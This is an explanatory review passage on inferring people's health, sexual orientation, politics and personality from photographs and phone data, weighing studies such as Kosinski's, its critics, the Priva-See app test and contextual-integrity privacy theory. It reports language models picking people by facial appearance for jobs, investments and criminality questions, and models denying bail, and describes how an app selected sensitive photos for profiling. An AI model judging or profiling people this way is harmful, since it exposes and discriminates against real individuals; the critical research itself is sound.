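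*Improving Face Age Prediction by Using Multiple-Angle Photos* found that side views were almost as good as front views for estimating age, and that using both was better than using either alone. However, the photographs were police mugshots, which have plain backgrounds and neutral poses, so the findings may not apply to holiday pictures.

Many personal photographs don't show their owner's face. Liu and colleagues ran a specialised age-estimation model on PAPI, where most of the pictures show objects and settings. It scored 56.4 percent, compared with 70.2 percent for a VLM with a simple prompt. The VLM could use clothes and surroundings as well as faces. A program such as FaceAge couldn't assess someone's health from a photograph of their kitchen because it needs a face, and a VLM could only guess from objects such as medicine bottles.

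There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers ask leading models for specific diagnoses from ordinary snapshots and check the answers against medical records. To measure false alarms, such a test would need albums from people with and without each condition, with photos taken on similar cameras in similar places. It would also need far more healthy people than sick ones, as in the general population.

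## Reading personality, politics and sexual orientation from faces

Researchers have trained software to guess people's personality, politics and sexual orientation from portraits, and it does better than chance. It is less obvious why these traits would show in a face than why an illness would, and researchers disagree about what the software detects.

### From a face to a list of numbers

These studies often reuse facial recognition software built to identify people. A neural network turns a picture of a face into a long list of numbers, called a face descriptor. In training, the network learns to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The individual numbers rarely correspond to a nameable feature, such as the width of the nose.

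A second, much simpler model connects the numbers with a trait. Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, cropped each picture tightly around the face and used an open-source network to turn it into 2,048 numbers. A logistic regression, trained on other people who had stated their politics, then multiplied each number by a learned weight, added up the results and converted the total into a probability that the person was conservative. Replacing the regression with a deep neural network hardly improved the predictions, so the simple model was enough to extract most of the political information in the numbers.

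This method isn't specific to politics, so an organisation that already runs facial recognition could guess other traits from the same numbers if it had enough labelled examples.

### Telling two people apart

In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans* (2018), Wang and Kosinski applied the method to sexual orientation, using 35,326 pictures from public profiles on an American dating website. The users were white and identified themselves as gay or straight. Kosinski's later study of politics used one picture each of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. About 90% of them came from a dating website, and the rest were American Facebook users who had volunteered their data.

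Both studies scored the algorithm on pairs of people. Given a gay man and a straight man, for example, it had to identify which was gay, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Pair to tell apart | Photographs of each person | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gay man and straight man | One | 81% |
| Gay man and straight man | Five | 91% |
| Gay woman and straight woman | One | 71% |
| Gay woman and straight woman | Five | 83% |
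| Conservative and liberal, US dating website | One | 72% |
| The same, matched for age, sex and ethnicity | One | 68% |
| Conservative and liberal, US Facebook | One | 73% |
| The same, matched for age, sex and ethnicity | One | 71% |

People do much worse than the algorithms, and Kosinski puts their accuracy at about 56 percent for sexual orientation and 55 percent for politics. On the Facebook sample, the algorithm also did better than a 100-item personality questionnaire, which was 66 percent accurate at distinguishing conservatives from liberals.

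The models predicted politics partly from demographics, because older people, men and white people in the United States are more likely to be conservative. But accuracy fell by only about 3.5 percentage points on average when the two faces in each pair were matched on these traits. Models trained on one group, such as American dating-site users, averaged 68 percent accuracy on the others, so they did not rely only on patterns specific to one website.

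### Why 91 percent on pairs is not 91 percent on people

Every pair in the orientation test contained exactly one gay person, but someone looking at a stranger's profile has no such guarantee, and most strangers are straight. Kosinski and Wang give an example in *Author Note*, their reply to critics, with 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. The algorithm scores each man about as accurately as it did from five photographs, and the user decides how many of the highest-scoring men to flag.

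| Men flagged | Gay | Straight | Gay men missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 61 |
| 30 | 23 | 7 | 47 |
| 100 | 47 | 53 | 23 |

If the model flags 100 men as gay, 53 of them are straight, and it misses 23 gay men. That is 76 mistakes, compared with 70 if it labeled everyone straight. Flagging only ten men makes the list reliable but misses nearly all the gay men in the group.

Five photographs are also a generous assumption. With only one, about 30 of the 100 flagged men would be gay, if the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width. (The same assumption gives 44 for five photographs, close to the 47 in the example.)

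Kosinski and Wang reply that the total number of mistakes is the wrong measure, because the algorithm concentrates gay men on the list. A random 100 men would include seven who are gay, so 47 is nearly a sevenfold increase. They are right that this is dangerous, because a government that punishes homosexuality might not mind that half the people on its list are straight, and they would be in danger too.

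Conservatives and liberals are closer to equal in number, so the base rate matters less for politics. The bigger problem is that Kosinski excluded about half of the dating website's users, who had called themselves centrist, libertarian or something else, or said they didn't know. On the same bell-curve assumption, 72 percent accuracy on pairs means about 66 percent accuracy on individuals in an evenly split group. If the algorithm had to call every user, including those excluded, either conservative or liberal, it would label only a third of them correctly.

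### Face shape or presentation

Wang and Kosinski averaged the faces of the people their algorithm rated most likely to be gay or straight. In these averaged images, gay men had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men, while lesbians had larger jaws and smaller foreheads than straight women. The researchers linked these differences to the prenatal hormone theory, which holds that exposure to male hormones before birth influences both sexual orientation and facial shape.

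Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell (2018), in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, offered a more ordinary explanation. They noticed that the average straight woman seemed to be wearing eyeshadow and the average gay man glasses. They then asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits, and also asked about their gender and orientation.

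Straight women wore eyeshadow much more often than lesbians. Gay men and lesbians wore glasses more than straight people and were more likely to say they liked how they looked in them, which suggests a difference in taste rather than eyesight. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75 percent more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache. They were also 39 percent more likely to work outdoors, which could explain why the average straight man's face was darker. Wang and Kosinski had suggested hormones as a cause of both the facial hair and the darker skin.

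Survey answers alone were nearly as accurate as the algorithm at identifying which of two women was lesbian. Guessing that the woman who wore eyeshadow was straight, and choosing at random if both or neither wore it, was right 63 percent of the time. A simple model that added six questions, about makeup, lipstick, hair length, glasses and outdoor work, was right 70 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the algorithm. Guessing that the taller woman was lesbian, which relies on the body rather than style, was right only 51 percent of the time.

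This shows that presentation carries enough information to produce the algorithm's score on women, but not that the algorithm used that information. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also give no comparable rule for men, on whom the algorithm scored 81 percent.

The critics attribute the differences in face shape to camera angle. A picture taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the nose and forehead smaller, and they suspect that straight men tend to take selfies this way. Straight women may hold the camera higher, and gay men and lesbians may hold it level with the face. The nostrils and eyebrows in the averaged faces fit this pattern, but the critics did not measure the angles of individual photographs.

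### The replies and the later tests

Kosinski and Wang accept that gay and straight people groom themselves differently on average, but maintain that their faces differ in shape too. They argue, among other things, that the network had learned to recognise the same person in different pictures, and so to concentrate on features that don't change. This is only partly true, because the network's output also reflects pose and expression. In an experiment by the researcher Tom White, cited by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, a classifier used output from the same network to pick out every face turned to the right among 576 images, and distinguished smiles from neutral expressions 92 percent of the time. Some kinds of presentation are also stable. Glasses, for example, can help a network recognise someone who wears them in most of their pictures.

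Wang and Kosinski's algorithm also did about as well on Facebook pictures as on dating photographs, which the researchers offer as evidence that dating photographs are not unusually revealing. But people choose their Facebook pictures too. In an early study that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe, human judges identified gay men with about 58 percent accuracy from pictures the men had posted themselves, but with only 52 percent accuracy from pictures that friends had posted.

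The outline of the face is better evidence for a difference in shape because it contains no eyeshadow or glasses. Kosinski and Wang report that the outline alone gave an accuracy of over 70 percent for men and over 60 percent for women. However, the outline changes with the angle of the camera. Kosinski and Wang also consider it important that the differences fit the hormone theory, but camera angle would produce the same differences in the jaw, nose and forehead, so the fit doesn't favour either explanation.

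Kosinski and Wang name two independent replications, by Leuner in 2019 and Wang in 2022. Leuner confirmed that a model could predict sexual orientation from a new set of dating photographs. He also found that a model did better than chance on faces blurred so heavily that they retained little except colour and brightness. The basic result is therefore not due to chance, but replicating it with more dating photographs can't show how much of it comes from bone structure. *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, by Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), makes the broader objection that such studies strip the context from something inherently social.

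Photographs taken under controlled conditions are a better test, and Kosinski and other researchers later used them to test whether faces reveal political views. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence can predict political beliefs from expressionless faces* quotes him as saying that much of the signal in profile pictures "likely comes from self-presentation", including expression and head position. He was surprised that people and algorithms could still predict politics from standardised pictures of expressionless faces, and took this as a sign that political views are linked to stable facial features.

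The link between faces and politics is weak. Even when the algorithm could also use age, sex and ethnicity, its predictions correlated at 0.31 with people's politics, which accounts for about 10 percent of the variation. When the researchers applied their model to ordinary photographs of 3,401 politicians and controlled for demographics, the correlation was about 0.13, which accounts for less than 2 percent. Conservatives tended to have larger lower faces. Even a stable feature like this need not be innate, since body weight changes the lower face and depends partly on how people live.

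There is less evidence from controlled studies for sexual orientation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say several studies found that human judges do no better than chance when the photographs control for pose, lighting, glasses and makeup. Kosinski and Wang read the literature differently, and say their judges did no better on dating pictures than earlier judges had on standardised ones. Neither claim settles what an algorithm could detect, because software may find clues that people miss.

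### Why a confounder does not remove the privacy risk

If glasses, makeup and camera angle explain the results, the studies provide no evidence that sexual orientation affects the shape of the face, but a gay man whose profile picture reveals his orientation is in just as much danger. Kosinski makes the same argument about politics. He concedes that expression, pose and other changeable features might fully account for his results, but points out that people would struggle to change them all consistently, even if they knew which ones mattered.

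His argument holds only where the confounder is present. A classifier that relies on how people pose for selfies might work well on dating profiles and fail on passport pictures or security footage. The drop from 58 to 52 percent when friends posted the pictures suggests that the source of the pictures matters. Styles also change, so a classifier that relies on glasses or beards may stop working within a few years.

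Some confounders belong to the dataset rather than the person, and learning them doesn't help a classifier infer anything about strangers. In one example from research on "criminal" faces, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention two computer scientists in China who reported nearly 90 percent accuracy at identifying criminals from ID photographs. McGill University describes a similar paper from George Mason University, since retracted because its researchers had not sought ethics approval, in which criminals and non-criminals were photographed in different circumstances. As with the official portraits of doctors and professors, a classifier could score highly just by recognising the type of photograph, which would not help it classify people in holiday pictures. Such a classifier could still do harm if a police force trusted it.

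Kosinski's political study is less open to this objection because both groups came from the same websites. He also measured some of the likely confounders in the Facebook photos. Head position alone distinguished conservatives from liberals 58 percent of the time, facial expression 57 percent, and glasses and facial hair 51 to 52 percent. Together they reached 59 percent, far below the algorithm's 73 percent. The remaining difference could come from face shape, or from things he didn't measure, such as makeup and lighting.

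### Personality scores and MBA careers

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) studied whether personality scores from faces are related to careers. They used software to score the faces in 96,000 MBA graduates' LinkedIn pictures on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They call these scores the "Photo Big 5".

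The scores predicted the rank of a graduate's business school, as well as pay, job changes and career advancement. They predicted these outcomes about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did, and were only weakly correlated with test scores. Graduates also tended to work in occupations that valued their supposed traits, and earned more when the match was good. These are average differences across a very large group. People of the same race or with the same degree earn very different salaries, so a predictor of similar strength is of little use for estimating any one graduate's pay.

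How well the scores measure personality is also uncertain. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can your face predict your salary* explains that the graduates took no personality test and that the evidence for the model's accuracy comes from other datasets. According to Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim*, the software came from a 2020 paper in *Scientific Reports*. Biometric Update's *AI researchers say personality judgments can be made based on photographs* reports that its developers trained it on 31,367 photographs from volunteers who had filled in a Big Five questionnaire. The best result for men was a correlation of 0.36 between predicted and self-reported conscientiousness, which accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation.

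A score can predict pay without measuring personality. Employers may prefer people who look conscientious, whether or not they are. Well-paid graduates may also buy better portraits, in which case salary would influence the score. The finding that the scores predict careers doesn't rule out either explanation, and an employer who used the scores to select staff could be repeating other employers' prejudices.

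Guenzel and colleagues themselves warn that the growing use of such scores to screen people raises concerns about individual autonomy and statistical discrimination (judging a person by the average of a group). Knowledge at Wharton adds that firms could use the scores in hiring and promotion without people's knowledge or consent, and that people cannot easily change their faces.

### Models that repeat human impressions

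Chatbots will also judge character from a face without being trained to. *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality* (Dolan, PsyPost, 27 September 2026) describes experiments in which they did so. The word "predict" in the headline is misleading, because the experiments did not test whether any prediction was true.

In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) showed models pairs of computer-generated faces and asked which person was more competent or trustworthy. Earlier researchers had used people's ratings of many faces to work out which features made a face look competent or trustworthy, and then altered faces to have more or less of those features. Lehr and colleagues counted an answer as "expected" if the model chose the face that people would typically rate higher. The faces did not belong to real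 people, so there was no actual competence or criminal record to check the answers against.

GPT-4o chose the expected face 88 percent of the time for competence and 73 percent for trustworthiness. Asked which person was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to run a Ponzi scheme, it chose the less trustworthy-looking face 69 percent of the time, and 91 percent for the pairs that differed most. The researchers had run a pilot to find extreme questions that GPT-4o would answer, so the experiment doesn't show how often it refuses such questions in general.

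Lehr and colleagues also asked models whom to hire as a university president, whose start-up to invest in, and whom to choose to manage a retirement portfolio. Three newer models chose according to looks more often than GPT-4o did.

| Model | Chose the competent-looking face as more competent | Recommended that person in the three decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 97.0% |
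| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 89.4% |

The researchers estimate that people would choose the expected face for competence only about 63 percent of the time, and suggest that the models amplify a human bias. The difference may partly be due to the models' greater consistency. People disagree about faces, which pulls their combined figure towards 50 percent, whereas a single model tends to give the same answer each time. The prompts also included an instruction to rely on instinct when unsure. An employer's software would probably process a CV as well, and the experiments don't show how much a face would matter then.

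The models had evidently learned a general idea of what a trustworthy face looks like. GPT-4o even applied it to rhesus macaques: in 66 percent of pairs, it chose the monkey that people had rated as nicer. PsyPost's *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* also reports that ChatGPT's ratings of faces generally follow average human opinion. This agreement is not evidence of accuracy, because people's judgements of character from faces have little or no basis in reality, according to Lehr and colleagues. Kosinski and Wang disagree, saying that people judge traits from faces slightly better than chance.

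The two kinds of study take their labels from different sources. Kosinski compared his algorithm's guesses with what people said about their own politics, so a high score means that the pictures contained real information about those politics. Lehr and colleagues compared the models' answers with other people's first impressions, so their scores measure only how closely the answers match those impressions.

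An experiment with artificial faces shows how easily stereotypes could be mistaken for signs of sexual orientation. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) had image models from Google and OpenAI alter 1,002 AI-generated faces to look "gay" or "straight", without adding flags, symbols or extra people. Classifiers could then tell the "gay" and "straight" pictures apart with 83 to 88 percent accuracy, as high as many scores in the dating-site studies. The people in the pictures did not exist, so this accuracy came entirely from the image models' stereotypes. Both companies' models usually refused to say which of two people was more likely to be gay.

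Errors matter more when a model's output informs a decision about a real person. Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Judging by Appearances?*, tested VLMs on predicting bail decisions, since developers could now give a model the defendant's picture along with the case report. The models performed poorly across several combinations of demographic groups and, with very high confidence, denied bail to people who deserved it.

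## What a test on 465 people's phones found

Radway and colleagues ran their app, Priva-See, on the phones of 465 Americans and asked the owners whether its guesses were right. Most other tests of whole photo collections have used either pictures that volunteers chose or invented people. Only some of what Priva-See found came from photographs.

### How the app made its guesses

The researchers recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They aimed to recruit equal numbers of Android and iPhone users, and paid each participant $15 for about half an hour. Roughly half of the eligible people declined, so the sample may lean towards people with less to hide. Still, the participants' average score on a standard questionnaire about privacy concerns was similar to those in earlier studies.

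The app asked for access to photographs, location, contacts, calendar and, on iPhones, reminders. Participants could grant partial access, but had to share at least ten photographs and 30 contacts. The app then uploaded up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, up to 5,000 contacts, the phone's current location and ten photographs.

The app chose the ten photographs using rules meant to find sensitive information. It gave priority to screenshots, pictures the owner had marked as favourites, pictures in folders with words such as "private" or "secret" in their names, and pictures with GPS coordinates. It treated the most common location as the owner's home, and pictures from the most distant locations as records of holidays or other notable events. It also sharpened images of receipts and identity documents so that a model could read the text.

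Two open models made the guesses. Llama 3.2 Vision (90 billion parameters) analyzed the photographs, and Llama 3.3 (70 billion) handled everything else. A final step selected the draft guesses most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate. Each participant rated five of these on how accurate each one was and how comfortable they were with it. The app then showed them the model's stated reasons, which they also rated.

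### What the participants said

Five guesses for each of 465 people makes 2,325 in total.

| Participant's rating | Share of guesses |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

Radway and colleagues describe the top group as "completely accurate", but the option participants chose was just "Accurate", which is easier to agree with.

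About a quarter of the guesses were about where someone lived or went, and 17.4 percent were about money. Medical conditions came up in 8.5 percent (198 guesses) and mental health in 2.6 percent (61 guesses). These percentages include wrong guesses, so they don't show how often the app was right about someone's health.

In one guess that a participant confirmed, the app inferred attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from calendar entries about the side effects of Concerta, a drug for that condition, and about having taken it for two months. The entries named the drug, so the inference was simple. In another, the app concluded that someone belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints because many people in the area did. The same reasoning would have been wrong about any neighbour who wasn't a member.

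### What the photographs contributed

Photographs appeared in 15.1 percent of the models' stated reasons, the smallest share of the four kinds of data. Location had the largest, at 36.3 percent.

The low share may understate how much information photographs contain, because the app uploaded only ten of them, compared with potentially thousands of calendar entries and contacts. The final step may also have dropped guesses from photographs in favour of more promising ones from other data. And a model's stated reasons may leave out things that influenced its guess.

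A bigger problem for claims about ordinary photographs is that many of the chosen pictures seem to have contained text. The paper's appendix includes about 16 sample guesses that seem to draw on pictures. In all but one, the stated reason refers to something with text on it, such as a betting app, a Medicare web page, an overdue electricity bill or an identity card from a corrections facility. The exception refers to a tattoo on a participant's shoulder, which the model could identify without reading. The paper's clearest inference from an ordinary photograph, the one about the horse, was wrong about the participant.

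These samples may not be typical, because they come only from participants who agreed to share them. The paper also gives figures for pictures of identity cards (0.2 percent) and bank cards (0.2 percent), and for screenshots of social media (1.2 percent) and text messages (1.3 percent). If these are shares of all guesses, they account for 2.9 of the 15.1 percentage points. The rest could be other screenshots, ordinary photographs or a mixture.

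Participants said 52.9 percent of the guesses that cited screenshots were accurate, compared with 48.8 percent of all guesses. Radway and colleagues list screenshots, area codes, calendars and contacts, but not ordinary photographs, as the four most accurate sources.

The 48.8 percent figure is therefore not a good estimate of how often a model would guess correctly from someone's holiday pictures. The study is better evidence about apps, because permission to read a camera roll covers the screenshots in it, and a developer who wants to profile someone has good reason to look at those first.

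### Where the guesses went wrong

Radway and colleagues sorted participants' explanations of what was wrong into categories, and one complaint could fall into several. The percentages below cover complaints about both the models' guesses and their stated reasons.

| What was wrong | Share of inaccuracies |
|---|---|
| Wrong income | 33.3% |
| Wrong date or time, including outdated facts | 18.7% |
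| Right fact, wrong person | 11.9% |
| Reliance on an incorrect fact | 10.3% |
| Wrong age, race, gender or similar | 8.6% |

The app's income errors often came from treating people in wealthy neighbourhoods as wealthy. The sample may have made this error unusually common. About 29 percent of participants earned less than $25,000 a year, compared with 8.2 percent of the general population by the paper's figures, so neighbourhood averages would often have overstated their incomes. But income was also among the hardest traits to guess in the tests on photographs alone, so the sample probably doesn't fully explain the errors.

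A guess based on good evidence can still be outdated. One participant wrote that they had been involved in something "but no longer am". Old calendar entries or photographs may not show that the involvement ended.

In errors about the person, the app often attributed a fact about one household member to another. One participant said that her husband had a moderately high income and she did not. In a separate category, confused relationships, a participant said the app had attributed to them a message they had received. Radway and colleagues call such guesses "accurate-adjacent" and argue that they are still valuable to advertisers. That is plausible for household income, because a kitchen advertisement can reach either spouse, but less so for a medical condition if an insurer then attributes it to the wrong person.

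Only 70.3 percent of the guesses were definitely about the participant. Some were about "the user or someone close to them", 9.6 percent were about family members or relationships, and 0.8 percent were about someone else. (A guess could have more than one subject.) In one case, a calendar entry with a woman's name and the word "Ultrasound" revealed that a participant's sister-in-law was pregnant, although the sister-in-law had given the app no permission.

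### Whether the ratings measure accuracy

The participants' ratings are the study's only ground truth. They are probably good evidence for a specific claim, because people know whether they take Concerta, but it is easy to say yes to a vague one.

A guess about "you or someone close to you" is much more likely to be right than a guess about the participant alone. Suppose one person in twenty has a certain condition and a participant has ten people they consider close. If the condition affects these 11 people independently, the chance that at least one of them has it is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43 percent. A program that named that condition for every participant, without using anything on the phone, would therefore be right about 43 percent of the time.

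People may also accept baseless claims. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, gave 238 people made-up predictions about how they would invest, some of which supposedly came from an AI system. In the researchers' statistical model, the baseline validity rating for a favourable AI prediction was 5.1 out of 7, and unfavourable predictions scored about 1.2 points lower. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) connects such results with the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept general descriptions as uniquely true of themselves.

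This doesn't explain away Priva-See's results. A prediction about future investing is hard to check, whereas many of the app's guesses were about plain facts, and participants rejected 31 percent of them. Some ratings may also be too low, because a participant might deny something embarrassing or not know about a friend's illness.

The study needed a control, such as showing each participant a few guesses that the app had made about strangers. If people had rated 20 percent of those as accurate, compared with 48.8 percent of the guesses about themselves, the difference of about 29 percentage points would be a fair estimate of what the app learned from each phone. Without that comparison, it is unclear how many of the guesses rated accurate would have fitted almost anyone.

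The same weakness affects *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), in which 18 ChatGPT users rated 215 guesses drawn from their own conversations. The users rated 77.2 percent as accurate, but they had picked half of the guesses for standing out.

### The comparison with data brokers

For context, Radway and colleagues point out that major data brokers averaged only 24.4 percent accuracy on gender and age. The figure comes from *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (2019), in which Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield tested web-browser profiles that 11 brokers had labelled as belonging to men aged 25 to 54. On average, 24.4 percent of the labels matched what members of a survey panel had reported about themselves. Men of that age made up about 26.5 percent of internet users, so choosing users at random would have been slightly more accurate.

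Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the researchers could check only ages 25 to 44 for most of the combinations. Men in that range made up about 18 percent of users, according to the researchers' population figures, so the brokers may have done somewhat better than chance.

The comparison with Priva-See is much weaker, because the app could choose what to guess, while the brokers had to get two particular traits right at once. Neumann and colleagues also tested other kinds of targeting, which scored far higher.

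| Who guessed | What they guessed | Right | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data brokers | Man aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Ad-buying platforms | Man aged 25–54 | 59% | 26.5% |
| Data brokers | Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |
| Data brokers | Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |
| Data brokers | Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% |
| Priva-See | Whatever the models chose | 48.8% | Unknown |

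Comparing Priva-See with the brokers' sports labels would be just as misleading. It could make the brokers look far more accurate, but two-thirds of people are interested in sport anyway.

Other audits also show that the 24.4 percent figure can't be applied to the whole advertising industry. *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality* (2026) reports a similar figure for one vendor that linked devices to voter records, with age bracket and gender both matching in 21.8 percent of 119 links. But *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings* (2018) reports that Google showed the right age range for 67 percent of logged-in users, a wrong one for 9 percent and none for the rest. Google may simply have had those users' ages in their profiles. *Into the Unknown* (2026) notes that outside audits of advertising platforms disagree about how accurate the platforms' data is.

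A fair test would compare Priva-See and the brokers on the same traits of the same people. Radway and colleagues don't report how often their app was right about age and gender, the one result they could have compared with the 24.4 percent. Their claim that the app's guesses were often more specific is better supported. A broker's label such as "interested in fitness" reveals much less than the name of someone's medication.

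### Whether a company would do better

Radway and colleagues argue that their accuracy figures are a lower bound on what a large company could achieve. Their models had no special training for advertising and ran on eight graphics processors. They used ten photographs per person and had to finish within three minutes so that participants wouldn't give up. A company could process a whole camera roll with a better model over several days.

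A test with better tools would almost certainly find more. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a dossier on a named person from sources anyone can query online. On intrusive questions about consenting volunteers, AI agents matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers rated their dossiers as highly accurate and estimated that each represented a median of 30 hours of human work. In one case, the agent worked out a home address from a family's email domain, which contained the house number and an abbreviation of the street name. A result that specific is hard to explain as a vague guess that happened to fit. However, the agent had no access to private photo albums, so the study shows only what better tools can do with public information.

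Priva-See showed only the five guesses it selected as likely to be among the best. A company that wanted a fuller profile would have to keep weaker guesses too, and the share that were correct could fall below 48.8 percent even if it learned far more about each person. More computing power can't reveal someone's salary if nothing on the phone indicates it. More photographs might help with outdated facts, since a long series can show that a job or a relationship has ended.

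The lower-bound claim is therefore reasonable for how much a company could learn, but not for the percentage of its guesses that would be right. There was also no control to show whether vague guesses inflated the ratings. If they did, 48.8 percent may be too high even for Priva-See.

### Comfort with right and wrong guesses

Participants tended to be more comfortable with accurate guesses than with inaccurate ones. They were somewhat or very comfortable with 66 percent of the accurate guesses, but with only 27 percent of the extremely inaccurate ones. The overall correlation between accuracy and comfort was weak, at 0.26.

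Participants who disliked an accurate guess cited the sensitivity or privacy of the information in 65.3 percent of their explanations. One objected to a guess about addiction recovery because it might expose people they knew. Some errors were welcome: a participant whose income the app had overestimated was happy for people to think it was high, though another worried that the tax authorities or a burglar might believe it.

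Earlier research is divided. In *What Does It Mean to Be Creepy?*, Reitinger, Wen and colleagues had 200 people use a browser extension that displayed what online trackers could learn about them. Participants found the more accurate displays creepier. But the same paper cites studies of guesses by Twitter and Google in which people were more comfortable with more accurate guesses, as they were with Priva-See.

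The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. Priva-See asked, "Are you comfortable with this inference made by AI?" Someone could answer no because the guess was wrong, without finding it creepy. Lee and colleagues also found that people believe favourable predictions more readily, and people are probably more comfortable with those predictions too, which could produce the correlation.

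Surprise seems to matter too. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, participants gave an average comfort rating of 1.74 out of 5 to the 23 guesses they found both intrusive and surprising, and 3.17 to the 12 they found intrusive but expected. These are small samples, but the difference fits many participants' objections about how the system could have known.

### Willingness to share afterwards

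Participants rated how comfortable they would be giving a social-media app access to each of four kinds of data, before and after using Priva-See. Their comfort fell for all four. The table shows the chance, calculated from the published statistical results, that a typical participant would be somewhat or very comfortable.

| Data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Camera roll | 52% | 26% |
| Calendar | 41% | 24% |
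| Location | 40% | 24% |
| Contacts | 19% | 12% |

(The contacts row deserves less trust. Its published confidence intervals are about 50 times narrower than those for the other data, which suggests that something went wrong in the calculation.)

Comfort with sharing the camera roll fell most, although photographs appeared in the fewest stated reasons. It also started highest, so it had more room to fall. Many people may not have thought about what their camera rolls contained until an app searched them for screenshots. In written answers, 21.5 percent of participants said they now better understood what data these permissions covered, and 14 percent said they better understood what a model could infer from that data.

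For the camera roll, people who were less comfortable with the guesses became more reluctant to share. The estimated effect of accuracy was in the expected direction, but its 95 percent confidence interval (−0.494 to 0.056) included zero, and there was no clear sign that accuracy and discomfort had an extra effect in combination. These results support only the discomfort part of Radway and colleagues' claim that comfort with sharing fell most among people who found the guesses both accurate and uncomfortable.

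Fifty-two percent of participants said they would change how they grant permissions, and 28 percent said they would not. Thirteen people said they would be more comfortable sharing. The study had no control group that answered the same questions without seeing guesses, and Radway and colleagues acknowledge that people in a privacy study may exaggerate their concern. The researchers use these answers to argue for clearer warnings when apps request access, but did not check whether anyone later changed a setting.

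## Harms to people who disclosed nothing

People who tried Priva-See could read the app's guesses and object to them. When a stranger, an employer or a data broker analyses someone's photographs, that person usually doesn't see the guesses and loses control over who knows what about them. For example, a man may have told his wife about his epilepsy but chosen not to tell his manager. If software correctly guesses his condition for the manager, it overrides that choice, even if the manager never acts on the information.

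People who disclosed nothing also lose the protection that effort used to provide. Guessing their traits from a photograph now takes so little work that it can happen even if nobody is particularly interested in them.

### What the photograph was shared for

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why it can be wrong to infer undisclosed traits even from a photograph that was never secret. She developed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public, where people have hidden nothing. Under the theory, information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. A patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, accepts that the theory may now be the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded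 scholars in law and computer science.

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a flow of information by five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the "transmission principle", or the conditions under which the information passes. Suppose Anna photographs a birthday cake in her kitchen and sends the picture to her sister through a photo-sharing app. A box of metformin, a diabetes drug, is on the counter behind the cake. The company that runs the app analyses the picture with a VLM and sells the result to a life insurer.

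| Parameter | What Anna expects | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anna | Anna |
| Sender | Anna | The company |
| Recipient | Her sister | A life insurer |
| Type of information | A birthday | A probable illness |
| Transmission principle | Sharing within the family | Sale without Anna's knowledge |

The two flows of information have only their subject in common. On Nissenbaum's account, Anna gave her sister a picture of a cake, and the sale to the insurer is a different flow that needs its own justification. If privacy meant secrecy, Anna would have given it up by sending the picture. Nissenbaum's theory doesn't condemn inference itself. If Anna's sister noticed the box and drew the same conclusion, that would break no rule in most families.

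The company could reply that it holds the picture lawfully and has only reasoned about it. Nissenbaum describes this as the prevailing view in the data industry. Its defenders appeal to free speech and the right to use what one owns. This view implies that the norms for a picture of a cake also cover any diagnosis that software derives from it. She replies that nobody would defend making a fertiliser bomb by saying that its ingredients are harmless and easy to buy. Likewise, how the company arrived at the diagnosis doesn't settle whether the company may sell it.

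Nissenbaum adds that the danger of a product can justify tighter rules for its ingredients, as when the US government proposed requiring buyers of large amounts of ammonium nitrate to register. For photographs, this would mean protecting a picture of a kitchen more strictly because of what a model can infer from it. That seems hard to do in general, since a model can infer something from almost any picture.

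The theory is also less helpful where people have no settled expectations. Most people would agree about selling a diagnosis, but perhaps not about an app that guesses someone's hobbies. Nissenbaum accepts that there may be no established norm to compare a new technology against. One then has to weigh the benefits and harms to the people affected, the effect on wider political values, and the purposes of the setting, such as healing in medicine. The answer may also depend on what the picture shows. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) contrasts asking a model to locate a public landmark with asking it to locate a private home.

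### When the guess is right

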